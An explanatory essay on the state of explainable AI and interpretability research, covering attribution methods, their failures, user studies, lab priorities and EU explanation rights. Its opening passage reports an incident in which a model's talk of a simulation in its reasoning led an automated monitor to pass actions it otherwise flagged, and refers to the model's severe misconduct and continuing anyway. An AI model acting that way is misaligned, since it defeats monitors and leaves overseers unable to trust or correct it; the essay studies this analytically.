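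Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Mythos 5 fits that ranking poorly, because one of the company's automated monitors flagged about 50% of the model's actions when the reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it could read the reasoning. The talk of a simulation in the reasoning had led the monitor to classify the actions as acceptable. The most useful evidence in this incident was how the model acted when researchers changed the facts it was given, rather than its account of itself or its activations.

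Anthropic was investigating its own models, and its tests before release had not led it to expect misconduct this severe. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. Outsiders can check Anthropic's reading of the transcript, but they can't repeat its analysis of the activations from the transcript alone.

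## How mature explainable AI is

A mature field of explainable AI would meet standards similar to those doctors expect of a blood test before they rely on it. Doctors want to know what the test measures, how it did on samples whose contents were already known, whether a second laboratory gets the same result, whether the result predicts illness, and whether patients are better off for taking the test. Explainable AI would similarly need agreed definitions, tests with known answers, results that replicate, explanations that predict new behaviour, and proof that explanations help people.

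Explainable AI has made real progress on tests with known answers, but its record on the other standards is mixed or poor. It is weakest at proving that explanations help people, although helping people is its purpose.

Explainable AI still lacks precise definitions. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, note that researchers generally use "explainable" and "interpretable" to mean the same thing. Those who study language models haven't agreed on what a feature is, or how much an explanation can leave out and still count as faithful. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding in terms of prediction and control. Theirs is the most useful definition because experiments can show when researchers have fallen short of it, but researchers haven't agreed on how accurate the predictions need to be.

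### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

The best-known methods in explainable AI are older than today's chatbots. They give each part of an input a score for how much it mattered. (This literature calls the parts of an input "features", so in its titles the word means a pixel or an applicant's income, not a pattern of internal activity.)

A saliency map highlights the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. The simplest version calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score for "dog", for example, would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using the weights as the explanation.

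SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and scores each input by its average contribution. Suppose a lender's model gives a typical applicant 10 points. It gives 20 points to someone with Maria's income and typical savings, 14 to someone with her savings and a typical income, and 30 to Maria herself. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes after savings, so its score is 13. Savings add 4 points if they come first and 10 if they come after income, so their score is 7. The two scores add up to 20, the gap between Maria and the typical applicant.

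These methods spread quickly because their results are easy to read and often look right. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned by replacing its trained weights with random numbers. The maps could still look plausible, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts. A map that outlines a bird may therefore reflect only the edges in the photograph. Heap and colleagues later ran the same kind of control on sparse autoencoders and found that these, too, could produce plausible results from randomized networks.

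### Equal scores, opposite advice

Even a method that passes this check can mislead people about what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output on a baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

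Here f(x) is the output for input x, and φ₁ to φₚ are the scores. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

For example, suppose two lenders each score applicants with a model whose only input is income, measured in tens of thousands of euros, and the baseline is an income of zero.

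| Income | Lender A's score | Lender B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 (the applicant) | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |

Because SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness, they must give income a score of 6 for both lenders. The explanation is the same for both, even though a pay rise would help the applicant with lender A and hurt them with lender B.

The example also shows how methods can disagree about a single case. If lender B's score changes at a steady rate between the incomes shown, its gradient at the applicant's income is −2, while SHAP gives +6. Both calculations are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change from the applicant's current income and SHAP measures the difference from the baseline. People make mistakes when they use the SHAP score to decide what to change.

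Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any complete and linear method, provided the models are flexible enough, as neural networks easily are. If someone uses only the scores to decide between two possible behaviours of a model, such as rising or falling with income, then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't. A person who ignores the scores and says "rising" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which also add up to 1. The scores therefore don't guarantee that a person will do better than guessing.

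This result is about the worst-case model, and real models might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the scores showed which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was about as good as guessing on images.

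The alternative they recommend is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose an output can change by at most L for each unit of change in an input, and a user wants to detect a change in output of at least ε when the input moves by up to δ. With n random trials, the chance of detecting it is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance. But the number of trials needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 trials for ten pixels of a watermark.

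Ranking inputs by importance is also a problem when the inputs are correlated. Suppose two models predict loan defaults equally well from salary and income tax, which rise and fall together, but one happens to rely on salary and the other on tax. A faithful ranking has to put salary first for one model and tax first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. A method can avoid this by calling the inputs tied, but then it no longer ranks them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no method can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair, in this situation. A bank that retrains its model could therefore refuse the same customer twice and give a different main reason each time, without making a mistake.

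### Tests with known answers

Neuroscientists have run a control similar to the random-network one. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of comparisons. With a 5% threshold, 1,000 comparisons of pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

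*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, an early language model, using random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of BERT's activations appeared to track whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The usual statistical correction would remove the first finding but not the second, because a random network still passes on some information about the words it receives, and words such as "awful" help predict whether a review is positive.

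Researchers can now test explanation methods on random networks, artificial activations built from known features, or models with planted flaws. All three tests have exposed problems in methods that had looked convincing, and this is the best sign of maturity in the field. But the tests are not yet routine, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* urges researchers to report uncertainty and compare their findings with such controls. No equivalent test exists for a real model's reasoning on a hard problem, because nobody knows the right explanation in advance.

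### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

A method can pass a control without settling which explanation is correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

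A network can compute XOR in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It can also check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The answers are always the same, but the intermediate steps differ, so anyone explaining how the network works has to specify which steps it uses.

The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still gave every correct answer with the rest removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps that matched the activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all, and most were incompatible with one another.

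Interventions didn't show which of two candidate algorithms the network was using. The researchers searched for neurons that could be carrying out each algorithm's steps, then changed those neurons' activations and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, presumably because it left less spare capacity. Language models are far larger and trained on far more tasks, so these results don't show how many explanations would fit a language model. Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear in larger models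 needs to show why.

The results cast more doubt on some claims about language models than on others. The swap from "Texas" to "Byzantine Empire", for example, is still good evidence that Claude uses a stored place to choose the capital, because any other explanation would have to include that fact. A complete attribution graph describes much more of the computation, and a different graph might fit the same experiments equally well.

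Some researchers think this doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. This argument holds when the explanations agree on everything people want to know. But someone investigating an incident like the one with Mythos 5 needs to know whether the model believed it was in a simulation or was looking for an excuse to continue, even though both accounts predict that it would carry on.

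### Circuits that change with the sample

A result should at least hold when the analysis is repeated on a new sample of the same data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested this on circuits in GPT-2 and two small Llama models, using three standard tasks. In one task, the model has to complete a year so that it is later than another year in the prompt.

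Researchers usually find such circuits by giving every connection in the model a score:

score = output with the connection's value taken from an altered prompt − normal output

Studies that look for circuits average each connection's effect over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects. But a connection that matters a lot on one prompt may hardly matter on the next. If its effects average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.50, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05, so a new sample could easily give 0.06. With a cutoff of 0.08, the second study would leave out a connection that the first included in the circuit.

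To measure the effect of sampling, the researchers drew 100 new datasets from each original one, with repeats allowed, and searched for the circuit again each time. They scored the similarity of two circuits by dividing the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 60 of them shared, would score 60/140, or 0.43. The circuits were unstable when the researchers resampled the data, reworded the prompts or changed the method's settings. The fast approximations used on larger models added more noise.

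A circuit is meant to apply beyond the examples researchers used to find it, but it may capture quirks of those examples instead of a concept. Attribution graphs avoid this problem because each one covers only a single prompt. For circuits, *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a method that guarantees the circuit will stay the same when the examples change within set limits. This would make results easier to replicate, though a stable circuit can still be wrong.

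Broad findings replicate better than detailed ones. Several groups have found that models' written reasoning omits hints that decided their answers, and the main claims about the J-space partly replicated on Qwen. The exact contents of a circuit or a dictionary of features are much less reliable.

Researchers can often predict what a model will say after they swap one concept for another, which is a demanding test. They are much less able to use knowledge of a model's internals to predict its ordinary behaviour on a new kind of prompt. Explanations are also less needed for this, because anyone who wants to know how a model will respond can usually run it on similar prompts.

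### Whether explanations help people

Most explainable AI researchers don't check whether their explanations help anyone. Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on the subject. Of these, 253 used terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out.

The true share is probably a good deal higher. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback", but not "user study", a common name for such tests. The search would also have missed papers that described their experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. A smaller review by Nauta and colleagues in 2023 found a higher share, though still a minority. According to Suh and colleagues, it covered 300 papers from leading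 AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated explanations with users, while one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that look convincing.

Many of the tests researchers do run are weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Some tested only two or three experts, and many tested students instead of the doctors or pilots who would use the system. Many had participants compare the explanation with an obviously bad one, or simply asked whether they found it explainable, even though people can find an explanation clear and still be misled by it.

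Better studies measure whether explanations improve people's decisions, and their results are discouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made decisions using an AI system's predictions, accompanied by a language model's explanations that varied in persuasiveness. The explanations didn't meaningfully improve average accuracy, or how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. They made people follow the AI more often, and the increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong. People also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive. The study cites a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations often add no benefit beyond that of seeing the AI's prediction.

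*The explanation makes sense* (2026) measured how much explanations change people's minds. Participants classified news articles, saw an AI's label with an explanation, and could then revise their answer. They changed 19.9% of their decisions after detailed explanations and 7.5% after brief ones. The effect on persuasion is large, but a longer explanation gives people more reason to agree whether or not the label is right.

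Explanations can still help with some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when they had to spot fake hotel reviews. Explanations made little difference when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little that people couldn't already see for themselves. This seems the most useful finding for designers, because it suggests testing what people get wrong without help before choosing what to explain.

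The experiments may also underestimate what people could learn with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, identifies only ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task. People can hardly learn which explanations to distrust if they never find out when the AI was wrong, but a radiologist who uses the same system for years might learn this. This possibility is a reason to run longer studies, but it isn't evidence that explanations work.

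All of these experiments concern explanations for people making decisions. Much of the research on language models' internals is instead meant for engineers who test and repair the models. The closest thing to a user study for these engineers is the audits with planted flaws, in which some tools do help.

### Leading teams change their aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing a complete account of how neural networks work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, and that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of future AI systems. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which have objective results and are close enough to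 the real goal that success on them would count as progress towards it.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was one reason for the change. For much of 2024, its researchers tried to make SAEs rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active features. These measures improved, but nobody could say what the improvement would allow people to do. The researchers learned more once they tested SAEs on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, and compared them with simpler methods.

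In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given shortly after the announcement, Nanda cites the audit in which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. Nanda says the researchers took the model's activations on a prompt about being tested, subtracted those on a prompt about talking to a real user, and removed the resulting direction. They did not need a detailed map of the model. The example shows that partial understanding can be valuable. It is weaker evidence against seeking fuller understanding, because a better map might have shown how much of the change in behaviour came from reducing the model's suspicion that it was being tested and how much came from side effects.

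Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. The team is more cautious in its own post, writing that ambitious approaches might still work with more time and investment.

One reader objected under the post that scientists rarely know in advance what a discovery will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its applications. The objection is fair, and SAEs came out of open-ended research. But Nanda's team still allows such research, as long as people stop after a set period, ideally two weeks, and look for an objective test of what they have found. This rule would exclude a project that needs years before it can show anything, but following it would also have revealed the problems with SAEs earlier.

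Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction for somewhat different reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research on how models think. Lindsey emphasises the need for this work more than disappointment with past work. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so supervisors who read only text may miss more. Anthropic also has to explain to the public how models behaved in recent incidents, including attacks on real computer systems.

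These changes make an earlier promise harder to assess. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target for 2027 to "reliably detect most model problems", as quoted by Longterm Wiki. This is easier than understanding a whole model. Auditors have already found many planted flaws, but natural ones may be harder to find, and few audits have measured false alarms. Auditors may be able to detect most problems by the end of 2027, at least planted ones, but on present evidence they look unlikely to do so reliably.

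Researchers at Goodfire are more hopeful because they think that most neurons are already readable and that AI agents can read them, which would make something like the original goal achievable again. Investors seem to share some of this hope, since Longterm Wiki reports that the company was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, but that valuation doesn't show what the methods can do. The researchers disagree with Nanda less than it seems, because a model can be unreadable even if most of its neurons are readable.

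### What European law requires

European law already gives some people a right to an explanation, although researchers still debate what they can explain. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, which concerned a customer in Austria. A mobile phone company had refused the customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances too weak.

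The Court held that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the customer could demand to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

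Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when they are significantly affected by an organisation's decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. They can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter from Article 86.

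Part of this is easy to provide. An employer can say whether a person reviewed the system's recommendation, and how much weight it had, without knowing how the model works inside. A credit agency can rerun its model with a higher income or one fewer missed payment and report the new score. Such a test closely fits the Court's suggestion and is the kind of direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues found more dependable than SHAP. If the agency uses a simple scoring table, it can also state the principles exactly.

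Language models make the Court's demand much harder to meet. Suppose an employer uses one to screen job applications. The employer can change a detail in a CV and see whether the recommendation changes, but it could never test every detail, and no number of trials would reveal the principle behind the recommendations. The model can state its reasons clearly, which would satisfy the requirement to be intelligible, but nothing guarantees that those are the reasons it applied. Its weights record the procedure exactly, but they are as useless to the applicant as the formula that the Court rejected. Attribution graphs come closer to showing what the model did, but they fail on most prompts, and an applicant would need an expert to read one. For now, an employer who must be able to give the true reasons for each decision would do better to use a simpler model.
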